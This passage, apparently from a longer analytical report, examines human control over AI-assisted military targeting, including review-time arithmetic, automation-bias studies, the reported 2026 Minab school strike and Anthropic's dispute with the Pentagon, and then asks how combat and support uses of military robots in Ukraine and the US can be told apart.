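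A nervous headquarters then orders the sergeant to approve each shot. Engineers show her each target as a red square on a screen, give her three seconds to decide, and remove the transponder check because a person now makes the decision. She is in the loop, but a helicopter and a drone appear as the same red square, so there is less meaningful control over the gun than before, even though she approves every shot. Control can also fail if engineers restore the original design and the cable to the stop button breaks. The commander's judgment about where and when to use the gun is as good as ever, but nobody can interrupt the gun.

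### Where judgment sits in a network

The gun has one commander and one sergeant, while a targeting network divides decisions among more people. Somebody may have entered a building in a database ten years before the strike. Other people write the rules on acceptable harm to civilians, design the software that ranks targets, approve the strike and launch the weapon.

Software now does some of the work between these people. In Iran, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a target and drew up options for the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An officer who chooses among such options still makes a decision, but without seeing the ones the software left out.

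The last two jobs, approving and launching, can also merge. Palantir representatives told Janes that parts of the company's platform can run automatically until a person approves a target, after which the system connects the sensor to the weapon. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, describes trials in which a soldier did this from a phone or tablet. This saves time, but it removes a gun crew who might have questioned firing at, for example, a building with a playground.

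To prevent a bad strike, someone needs both the relevant knowledge and the power to act on it. A network can easily leave these with different people. An analyst who notices that a building has changed may have no say over the target list, while the officer who approves the list may never see the analyst's note.

The people who write the rules have the widest power. A rule against striking any building without an image from the past 30 days would apply to every target, however tired the reviewers were. Rules also need staff to carry them out. In 2025 Hegseth polled top commanders about cutting the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. All of them wanted it kept intact, but he gutted it anyway, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). By August 2026 the department was considering a partial restoration.

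### Review time per target

A headquarters with 50 reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift a day, would have 600 hours of review to divide among the day's targets. The staffing is invented, but the target volumes come from American officials' claims or counts.

| Targets a day | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6 hours |
| 340 (average struck in Iran over 38 days) | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| 1,000 | 36 minutes |
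| 5,000 | About 7 minutes |

A reviewer with six hours per target can compare old and new satellite images, search for the building's name, look up who lives nearby and call the analyst who first listed it. With seven minutes, she can do perhaps one of these. The headquarters would need 2,500 reviewers to spend six hours on each of 5,000 targets a day.

The average review time per target overstates the time available during busy hours. If 500 targets arrive in three hours while 25 reviewers are on duty, each target gets nine minutes of review, even on a day when the average is 36 minutes.

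A sensible headquarters would spend more time on hard cases than on easy ones. At 5,000 targets a day, it could spend two minutes on each of 4,500 easy cases and 54 minutes on each of 500 hard ones. But a person or program would have to sort them first, and a building listed for years as part of a naval base would almost certainly be classed as easy.

The shortest reported review time comes from Gaza. In a 2024 +972 Magazine article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, an intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked as a suspected fighter, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine each target independently. A 20-second check would hardly count as review, though it would let the 50 hypothetical reviewers approve 108,000 targets a day.

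### Experiments on over-trust

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the software. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. Colin Holbrook and colleagues measured a severe case in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of aerial photographs, each with a symbol for friend or enemy. They then saw one of the photographs without its symbol, decided from memory which it had carried, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot gave randomly chosen advice, and participants could change their minds.

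When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers were right only about 50 percent of the time, which is what guessing would give. Participants trusted a more humanlike robot slightly more, but even the least humanlike one changed many minds. Participants had also seen pictures of civilian victims of drone strikes, so carelessness does not obviously explain the reversals.

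These results probably overstate the danger in a real headquarters. The participants were not trained officers and had only a fading memory to rely on, so it made some sense to defer to somebody who claimed to remember better. A targeting officer can check the file, but at seven minutes per target she has little time to do so, and her position becomes more like theirs.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some received advice labelled as coming from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants also gave more weight to advice from a human or machine described as highly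 competent or well tested.

If officers behave similarly, a one-day course might make them worse reviewers by turning their suspicion into overconfidence. The study doesn't establish this, because the researchers measured what people already knew about AI and didn't vary it. People who have learned about AI may differ in other ways, and the sample came from the public, not armed forces. The effect of describing a tool as well tested is more troubling, because armed forces describe new systems to their troops that way.

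Institutions can change how much people defer to machines. CSET's 2024 study of automation bias compared US Army crews on the Patriot air-defence system with US Navy crews on Aegis. The army had trained its crews to trust Patriot's automatic mode, while the navy put more weight on the captain's control. The study compared two organisations and was not an experiment. An Aegis crew also made a grave mistake in 1988, when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. People under enough stress can also trust a machine too little, as when crew members reported that the airliner was descending although the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing.

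### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

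Good public evidence points to the United States. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile launched from ships. Photographs of fragments match that missile, and a video from the same day shows one hitting the neighbouring naval base. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. News organisations also reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible.

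The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence had separated the building from the base by 2016, but could not determine when the school opened. A Washington Post investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reports that separate entrances were added at about the same time and that a play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. It also reports that the American target list described the building as a factory.

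Accounts of what went wrong inside the American system are less certain, because nearly all of them come from anonymous officials. They told the Times that the coordinates were based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the Pentagon's records on foreign forces. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the target database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry.

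CNN's sources partly blame senior commanders, who they say bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources say the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets.

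Officials disagree about the role of AI. Former officers cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the base was a "deliberate target", meaning that planners chose it in advance, probably from a list the military had compiled over decades. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. People would have reviewed the list again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack, and could have asked for software to compare old and new images if something seemed odd. Nobody has said publicly whether they did.

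Six months later, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had named old intelligence, old images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting as contributing causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time, and The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

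These accounts can fit together. People probably made the original mistake and failed to correct it, and software may then have carried the bad entry into a strike plan faster than anyone rechecked it. In that case, Palantir's program could have worked as designed, as the company says, and relying on it could still have contributed, as the investigators say. Choosing between this explanation and a simpler one that doesn't involve AI requires the investigators' evidence.

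O'Connor notes that the Pentagon had not published that evidence by 26 November, although a White House spokesperson had said in March that the department would release a full report. Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command kept it. As of early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review of a notable strike. An official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced this review and needed longer because the failures went back years. President Trump said he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". The Senate Armed Services Committee responded with a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he releases the findings, according to Amnesty International USA.

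### What human approval did at Minab

If the reports are right, humans were in the loop at several points before the Minab strike. People, rather than a machine, listed the building as a target, reviewed it repeatedly and approved the strike. The process still failed the tracking condition, because the plan did not change after the building became a school. The analyst who knew about the school in 2019 had no power over the target list, and the officers who approved the strike apparently did not know about the school.

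The commanders who bypassed the warnings, by contrast, had the power to wait and knew enough to see that waiting might matter. Suppose 200 of the first day's 1,000 targets had such warnings and each recheck took 36 minutes. The rechecks would take 120 hours in total, or less than two and a half hours for each of the 50 hypothetical reviewers. Getting fresh satellite images could take longer, but the United States and Israel had chosen the day the war began.

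The true number of warnings is not public. If only a few targets had them, ignoring them was a serious lapse. But if almost every target did, officers had probably learned to disregard them, and another alert would not have helped. Software could instead block the scheduling of a strike on any building with an expired record until a named person gave a reason for an exception.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that reviewers have so little time that mistakes are certain. Lack of time is a fair worry at 5,000 targets a day, but it does not explain an error that went uncorrected through years of peacetime. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said such deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up the same error. His explanation fits Minab better. He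 wants armed forces to check what each strike did and to ask for software features that protect civilians, which they rarely do.

One such feature, which some targeting experts want, is simple software that compares each target with public services such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. It would probably have flagged this school, whose existence was easy to find online, but it would not protect a family sheltering in a real barracks.

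Human review still has some value. Targets that reviewers remove never make the news, and nobody has published how many they removed before the war.

### Why keep a person approving each strike

One argument for having a person approve each strike comes from the law of war, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab broke this duty. The law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the military value of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plans. However, the law doesn't specify when the commander must make this judgment. For a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships, a commander can weigh harm against advantage beforehand,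 and the judgment holds as long as the facts don't change. The legal argument for approving each strike is therefore strongest where civilians come and go.

Supporters also say that approval gives the public someone to hold responsible, but this is true only if the approver had a real chance to refuse. Otherwise, the person who presses the button may only absorb the blame, a role the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. A lieutenant with seven minutes to decide and a false record to go on would be a convenient person to punish, but punishing her would not correct the record.

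A third argument concerns legitimacy. Many people think it wrong for a machine to kill someone whose death no person has considered. Defenders of autonomy answer that artillery crews have long fired at map coordinates without considering the individuals they might kill, and that victims have no reason to prefer a less accurate human. Albergotti compares the problem to self-driving cars, where a single accident can end a programme even if the cars are safer on average. An elected government still has a real problem if its citizens won't accept how it fights, and an army can't solve that problem by lowering its error rate.

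### Why relax the requirement

Jamming is the usual reason for letting drones attack without human approval. A drone that needs approval near its target cannot attack once it loses its link. Suppose pilots lose contact with 60 of 100 drones before identifying a target, and that software acting alone would use those 60 to hit 40 military vehicles and four other vehicles. Requiring approval would prevent all 44 hits. On a strip of front that civilians have left, the four other vehicles may be abandoned cars, and many commanders would accept hitting them to destroy the 40 military ones. In a town, the four may be carrying families. An army can therefore relax the approval requirement only in certain areas, and have the drones turn back or land if they drift outside them.

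Saturation attacks leave no time to approve each shot, which is a good argument for letting a gun that defends an airfield fire without that approval. The argument does not apply to an offensive with a very long target list, because planners can make time for approval by shortening the list or starting later.

Crews also die because of their control links, and a drone that needs no pilot after launch would let its crew leave at once. That is an important advantage, but relay drones, fibre-optic cable or satellite links could also let crews work from farther away while keeping a person in contact with the drone. These options add cost and weight, and they sometimes fail. Where they are available, letting a drone strike without human approval mainly saves equipment, which is a weaker reason than saving crews to accept more strikes on the wrong targets.

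Some steps, such as warning aircrews of threats, never needed human approval. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, relays a general's claim that AI cut the time to get these warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning makes a pilot turn unnecessarily. Brennan is concerned instead with AI recommendations to strike, and she wants analysts to know when to question them.

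### Commanders' responsibility

A commander is responsible for the orders she gives. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, she may also be responsible for crimes her subordinates commit if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on this basis after the Second World War.

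The doctrine of command responsibility fits networked weapons badly because it presupposes a crime by a subordinate. Software can't commit one, and a mistaken strike is usually not a war crime if nobody meant to attack civilians. Military law offers a lesser charge, dereliction of duty, which can cover negligence, but in practice armies often don't bring even that charge. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The aircraft had taken off early without a full briefing, its coordinates led to an open field, and the crew picked out a nearby building that seemed to match the description. Headquarters had the hospital on its list of protected sites. The military gave 16 people administrative punishments and put nobody on trial. Responsibility was spread across a network even though no AI was involved.

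If CNN's sources are right, the strongest case for individual responsibility for Minab is against whoever bypassed the warnings, because that person had notice of the risk. The strength of that case depends on whether a warning named this building or covered the database as a whole. The state's responsibility is simpler because a government answers for what its armed forces do, whichever officer was at fault, and it can pay compensation without convicting anyone.

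Companies generally say that responsibility lies with their customers. Palantir's head in Britain places it on the armed forces that use its software, according to MyJoyOnline. This is right for the decision to strike, but less convincing for faults that only the supplier could have seen.

Investigators also need records of how AI was used in a strike. In March 2026 a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is true, investigators cannot tell whether a software fault caused a death, or compare error rates with and without the software. Compared with the price of a Tomahawk missile, it would cost little to log what the software recommended, what the approver saw and how long they looked at it.

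### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier may also try to set its own limits. At the end of February 2026, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had rejected safeguards against using Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which threatened many of its commercial relationships, and Anthropic sued, as Fortune (2026) reports.

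The designation rested on two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked the full court to take up the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

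The government argues that elected leaders and their commanders should decide which lawful uses to make of a weapon, and that no army wants a supplier who might object in the middle of a war. Anthropic can answer that a company may refuse to sell for uses it considers unsafe, and that the Pentagon can buy from someone else. The security argument would apply to any vendor able to change its software remotely, but a vendor that has announced its objections gives the government more reason to worry. Whether that worry justifies a label that also harms the company's other business is a separate question from who should set the rules for weapons.

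Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would have been stricter than American policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons with senior approval. But it would not have affected most current military uses of Claude. In Maven a person approves the target, so the ban would not have applied to the strike on Minab, whatever Claude's part in it was.

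## Telling combat uses from support uses

A limit on autonomous weapons, whether set by a supplier such as Anthropic or by a government, requires a way to tell weapons from other equipment. A missile is easy to classify, but a ground robot that takes mortar shells to a front-line position and brings a wounded soldier back is harder, as is an unarmed drone whose video guides those shells onto a trench. Soldiers, officials and lawyers sort such machines by at least four criteria: the unit that owns them, whether they carry weapons, the job they do, and how directly that job causes harm.

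### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,769 supply and evacuation missions in November 2026, more than four times January's 7,511, according to the Ukrainian news digest *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* ("Ground robots have carried out more than 200,000 front-line missions"; h.ua, 2026). The monthly count first passed 30,000 in October (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast—and 203,000 Missions Prove It* gives the defence ministry's total for the year so far.

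Crews log each mission in Delta, and specialists at Brave1 verify it. The counts come from a scheme in which units earn points for recorded results and exchange them for equipment, so crews have good reason to log every trip. Better record-keeping, rather than new robots, probably explains some of the rise from the commander-in-chief's count of nearly 2,000 tasks in November 2025 to 7,511 two months later.

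A mission can also carry anything from a few batteries to half a tonne of timber, so weights are more informative than mission counts. h.ua reports that the National Guard's robots moved almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo, evacuated 499 soldiers and placed 143,000 mines and other obstacles. If the average load were 200 kilograms, the cargo would have taken about 31,000 trips, or about 60 for each soldier evacuated.

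Even 6,200 tonnes is small compared with what an army consumes. In 2023 European Security & Defence, a trade magazine, put daily artillery use in Ukraine at about 6,000 rounds, weighing 270 tonnes. The National Guard's entire robot cargo weighs as much as 23 days of shells at that rate. Trains and trucks still move most supplies, and robots take over for the last few kilometres, where drones have made driving a truck very dangerous.

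Robots can handle a large share of logistics on that last stretch. Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander, said they handled about 80 percent of the Third Army Corps' front-line logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). The figure is his estimate and covers only that corps.

Ground robots are used much more often for supply and evacuation than for combat. In the units that use them most, supply and evacuation make up about 19 of every 20 tasks, according to *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026), a blog post that draws on ministry data and a study by the Kyiv analyst Lesia Bidochko. The ministry's monthly totals cannot confirm this share because the recent ones cover only supply and evacuation. An earlier figure, more than 25,000 missions in August, also includes combat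 tasks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

Armed robots have had a harder time than supply robots. Ukraine sent 28 of them against Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones stopped the attack (Axe, 2026: *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). One failed assault proves little, but a plausible reason supply came first is that a supply robot can wait for fog or take a longer road, and the unit is fed if most of the loads arrive, while an assault robot has to go where the enemy is watching.

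### Minefields, cargo drones and inspections

Breaching means opening a lane through mines, wire and ditches so that other troops can pass, often under fire. In August 2026 the US Army tried this with uncrewed systems at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, in a trial called Project Sandhills 2.0. The trial used driverless trucks, robots carrying breaching equipment, mine detectors, drone swarms and anti-drone tools on the same obstacle problem (Oliverio, 2026, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*). Soldiers flew small Bumblebee V2 drones and planned their routes. An anti-drone turret needed a person's authorisation to engage.

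The trial was meant to collect feedback from soldiers and manufacturers, so it is not evidence that robots can breach a defended minefield. In a separate programme, the army chose four companies in July to build prototypes that can breach under enemy observation and fire, with operators out of sight of the obstacle. It plans an assessment for early 2027.

Cargo drones can fly over such obstacles but carry little. European Security & Defence reported in 2023 that the US Marine Corps' resupply drone needs a crew of two and carries about 70 kilograms over 14 kilometres. Moving 270 tonnes of shells a day with these drones would take more than 3,800 flights. They are better suited to resupplying a platoon that has run out of batteries or bandages. Gliders that a transport plane releases at high altitude carry more, about 750 kilograms over 50 kilometres, but each one flies only once.

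Fosnot's *Drones*, an article based on interviews with two drone managers at the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command, describes uses far from the front. Drones inspect aircraft tails so that people don't have to climb up to them, and AI helps identify parts and find defects. A security drone also patrols a perimeter in place of guards. In *Swarm Technology in Sustainment Operations*, Michelena (2025) proposes similar support for Army supply units, which guard their own camps with a rota of cooks, mechanics and drivers. Unarmed drones would watch the perimeter, or fly ahead of a convoy and recharge on the trucks.

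Some support systems are only software. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists forecasting maintenance needs among the things AI could already do. Suppose ten of a unit's 200 trucks will break down in the next month, and the software flags nine of them along with 19 of the 190 sound ones. Mechanics then inspect 28 trucks instead of 200 but miss one that will break down. The unit loses an afternoon if that truck stops in a depot, but the driver may die if it stops within range of enemy drones.

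### Sorting by unit

The oldest test, used for the tooth-to-tail ratio, classifies soldiers by their unit's main job. In McGrath's count, attack helicopter crews are combat troops, while medical evacuation helicopter crews belong to logistics. Combat engineers, who clear and lay obstacles, also count as combat troops, but engineers who build camps count as support. Most signal and intelligence units count as headquarters.

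His figures for the combat share of American forces overseas are:

| Force | Combat share |
|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 53% |
| Europe, 1945 | 39% |
| Korea and Japan, 1953 | 33% |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 35% |
| West Germany, 1974 | 27% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 30% |
| Iraq, January 2005, soldiers only | 40% |
| Iraq and Kuwait, January 2005, with contractors | 25% |

The last two rows describe the same war at the same time. Contractors cooked, drove and ran the camps, so counting only the soldiers in Iraq makes the force appear to have unusually little support. With the contractors and the base in Kuwait included, the force has the lowest combat share in the table.

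The tooth-to-tail ratio counts people, so it can classify a robot only by the unit that operates it. It also leaves out work that soldiers do outside their official jobs. Commanders often take labour "out of hide", sending riflemen to unload trucks or carry water while they officially remain combat troops. McGrath warns that the real tail may therefore be larger than the records show.

### Sorting by armament or function

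The Department of Defense applies a simpler test in Directive 3000.09, which excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. It also excludes mines and any system that is not a weapon system. The rule is easy to apply, since an inspector can see whether a parked machine has a gun. But it treats an unarmed drone that photographs a bridge for repair the same as one that directs shells onto the bridge.

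Grand-Clément instead sorts uses by task. She calls selecting and engaging targets "downstream" and lists 18 "upstream" tasks that come before them. Eight belong to command and control, seven to managing information, two to logistics and one to training. She leaves out medical care and routine administration such as payroll.

Upstream tasks include more than support. Among them are analysing targets, choosing weapons and estimating harm to civilians, which few soldiers would call support. Software that recommends targets is the hardest to classify under any of these tests. Grand-Clément argues that upstream tasks affect the later use of force, so they also raise questions about human control. She adds that decision-makers may find AI less controversial in these tasks, partly because it is less visible, and so may adopt it more readily.

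United Nations talks on military AI long dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons, but in late 2024 the General Assembly called for an examination of military AI beyond weapon systems, according to UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

### Sorting by closeness to harm

Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, published guidance on when this happens. An act has to meet three criteria:

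1. It is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
2. It causes that harm directly, either in one causal step or as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does so.
3. Its purpose is to help one side in the conflict to the detriment of another.

The guidance illustrates the second criterion with a civilian driving an ammunition truck. He is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities if he delivers shells to an active firing position at the front, but not if he drives the same shells from a factory to a port for shipment to a storehouse in the war zone. The truck is a lawful target on both journeys, but on the second an attacker has to count the driver's probable death as civilian harm.

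Neither physical distance nor indispensability determines whether someone takes a direct part in hostilities. A cook who brings soup to a firing position takes only an indirect part, while someone who plants a mine takes a direct part even if it explodes weeks later. Ammunition factory workers keep their protection from attack even though an army cannot fight without the factories, but one of several lookouts at an ambush loses his even if the others could have managed without him. In a drone strike, the ICRC treats the whole team as direct participants, including the people who mark the target and the radio operators who pass on orders.

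The ICRC criteria apply to civilians. An enemy may lawfully attack most soldiers whatever their job, including cooks, with medics and chaplains as the main exceptions. A military robot is an object, and the law has a separate test for objects, so applying the ICRC criteria to robots is only an analogy. The analogy is useful for judging how close a task is to causing harm, but it does not establish whether an enemy may lawfully attack the robot.

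### Six cases

In the table, "outside" means outside Directive 3000.09, and the function column counts upstream tasks as support.

| Case | By unit | By armament | By function | By closeness to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot carrying ammunition forward | Support | Outside | Support | Direct if it is going to an active firing position |
| Robot evacuating wounded and returning with ammunition | Support | Outside | Medical trip not covered; ammunition trip is support | Indirect with wounded; can be direct with ammunition |
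| Unarmed drone correcting artillery fire | Combat, if an artillery battery owns it | Outside | Combat | Direct |
| Communications relay | Usually headquarters | Outside | Support | Direct while it carries orders for a particular strike |
| Mine-laying robot | Combat, if combat engineers own it | Probably outside | Combat | Direct |
| Maintenance-forecasting software | Support | Outside | Support | Indirect |

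Only the maintenance software clearly counts as support on every test. The armament test gives the same result for all six cases, so it cannot rank them by danger. The mine-laying robot is "probably" outside the directive, which excludes mines without specifying whether a vehicle that lays them is armed.

The gap between what a system carries and the harm it can lead to is widest for the artillery-spotting drone. It carries no weapon, but if its operator misreads the map and sends a correction 300 metres off, shells may land on a village. The drone does the same work as a soldier with binoculars and a radio, and nobody would call that soldier support staff.

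Whether the relay and the two cargo robots count as combat or support systems depends on what they are doing at the moment. A relay may carry a supply request and, a minute later, the video for a strike. European Security & Defence describes robots that could finish a delivery and then stay to scout or give covering fire. Classifying tasks is more accurate than classifying machines, but much less convenient for officials, because they approve and buy machines.

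### What depends on the answer

The armament test determines which rules a US system must meet. A cargo robot that plans its own route unsupervised needs no approval under Directive 3000.09, though ordinary safety rules still apply. If a unit mounts a machine gun on it, with software that tracks targets for an operator, the directive's testing rules apply. If the software also selects the targets, the robot normally needs senior review as well.

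A support vehicle can be converted for combat in a workshop. Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, designed its Mission Master SP so that users can reconfigure it as a load carrier, an ambulance, a scout or a carrier for machine guns or missiles. Earlier trials of the load carrier would show that the vehicle can cross a ditch, but not whether the armed version's targeting system can distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

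The armament test seems too lenient for the artillery drone and the relay. An army could also ask how many people would have a chance to notice an unarmed system's wrong output before somebody fires. This usually doesn't matter for the maintenance software, because nobody fires anything. For the artillery drone, the answer may be one tired gunner. The army could then test the drone's coordinates as strictly as the gun's aim, without calling the drone a weapon.

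The distinction between combat and support uses has the greatest legal consequences for civilians who work on these systems. A company technician who repairs robots in a city workshop helps maintain an army's capacity, which the ICRC treats as indirect participation in hostilities. If she steers a robot carrying shells to a mortar crew in action, she probably loses her protection from attack while she does so. Armies that rely on manufacturers' staff near the front should tell them which tasks could end that protection.

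Uncrewed supply convoys may also be easier to attack lawfully than the civilian-driven convoys they replace. When a civilian drives a truck far from the front, an attacker has to weigh the driver's life against the value of the cargo, which isn't necessary when the truck has no driver.

An enemy may mistake a robot evacuating casualties for one carrying ammunition. The law of war protects vehicles that an army assigns exclusively to medical transport, even for a limited period, so a robot that carries shells forward and casualties back could in principle qualify on the return trip. But an enemy drone pilot who watched it deliver shells an hour ago will see the same small vehicle on the same track. Reserving some robots for the wounded would make the claim to protection more credible, but those robots would go forward empty each time, which a commander whose mortars are short of ammunition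 may not accept.

Budgets and force plans depend on classification too. In 1974 Congress forced the US Army to raise the combat share of its troops in Europe, and it counted whole battalions of infantry, tanks or artillery as combat. McGrath counts the clerks and mechanics in those battalions separately. Suppose a force of 10,000 has six combat battalions, each with 700 people, of whom 450 fight. Its combat share is 42 percent by Congress's method and 27 percent by McGrath's. If the army moves 300 mechanics from depots into the battalions to do the same work, the first figure rises to 45 percent.

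A single robot chassis could likewise be counted as a sustainment purchase when fitted with a cargo deck and as a combat vehicle when fitted with a gun. In October 2026 the US Army announced a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which Oliverio reports will bring autonomous systems into armour, artillery, engineer and supply units. Anyone comparing the command's spending on combat and support will need to know which test its accountants used to separate the two.

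### Whether the tail shrinks or moves

Replacing a driver with a robot should also reduce the number of support people needed, because a robot does not eat, sleep or need a hospital. Experts whom Grand-Clément consulted expected AI to cut the cost of logistics and allow smaller staffs in battalions and brigades. Uncrewed systems could also take over some guard duty. According to McGrath, two American combat brigades in Iraq in 2005 did little except guard large bases. Perimeter drones might have freed some of those troops to fight.

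But uncrewed systems also need people. A single FPV strike takes three to six people. European Security & Defence observed in 2023 that cargo robots still needed a human "shepherd" to work reliably. Air Mobility Command's managers told Fosnot that keeping training up to date is one of the main difficulties, and that constant jamming can be a serious problem overseas. Somebody also has to maintain the radio links, update the software and find spare parts, which is harder when an army flies as many types of drone as Ukraine's does.

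Batteries alone add a lot of work. The small Perdix drones that Michelena gives as an example of a swarm fly for 20 minutes. If recharging took 40 minutes, a convoy would need nine drones to keep three in the air, with nine launches and nine landings an hour.

Whether the total work rises or falls depends heavily on losses. In an invented example, a company at the front needs a tonne of supplies a day, and trucks can come no closer than five kilometres. Soldiers carrying 25 kilograms each would make 40 round trips, which is 100 hours of walking at four kilometres an hour, all within reach of enemy drones. A robot carrying 200 kilograms would make five. If an operator, a mechanic, and a technician for batteries and radios each work eight hours, the job takes 24 hours of labour, and none of them has to travel the route.

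Five trips a day make 150 a month. If the enemy destroys the robot on one trip in ten, the company loses 15 robots a month. If each replacement takes 100 hours to build, ship and prepare, that adds 50 hours of work a day, for a total of 74, which is still less than the 100 hours a day soldiers would spend on the road. If the enemy destroys the robot on one trip in five, the total is 124 hours. The two methods break even at a loss rate of about 15 percent, leaving aside lost cargo and the soldiers who would have died carrying it. Above that rate, robots increase the total support work but shift it to the rear, and many commanders would accept 124 hours in workshops and factories to avoid 100 on that road. Farr suggests judging ground robots by the hours of human exposure they avoid, and by that measure they succeed at either loss rate.

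The tooth-to-tail ratio might not show this gain. If 20 riflemen had been carrying the supplies, making two trips a day each, the army would already have counted them as combat troops. When robots take over the carrying, the riflemen return to their trenches, and the only change in the count is three more people counted as support.

Heavy losses of ground robots can also lead an army to send people on supply runs again. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that these hits forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs. The Ukrainian General Staff's tally is lower, at 3,213 since 2022. Some of the robots in the larger count may have survived being hit, which would explain part of the difference. The effect on Russian supply is plausible, but the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

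Drones also create demand for supplies. Farr notes that units now scatter and dig in to escape them, so they need more batteries, jammers and building materials at positions that are harder to reach. Spreading supplies across more vehicles also adds maintenance. Twenty driverless five-tonne trucks are harder to destroy than five 20-tonne trucks carrying the same load, but they have four times as many engines.

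The closest precedent is the US Army's change to motor vehicles between the world wars. Trucks carried far more per driver than horse-drawn wagons, yet the combat share of the force fell from 53 to 39 percent. Logistics and life support together grew only from 39 to 45 percent, while headquarters doubled from 8 to 16 percent. McGrath finds that headquarters also grew over the longer run, despite better communications. Uncrewed systems may turn out differently, since a truck still needed a driver. So far, the evidence from Ukraine supports only the narrower claim that robots take people off the most dangerous few kilometres of the supply route. Nobody has published a count of the operators, repair crews, programmers and factory workers who keep the robots running. Many of them are civilians, so a tooth-to-tail ratio that counts only soldiers would leave them out.

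## When targeting software counts as a weapon

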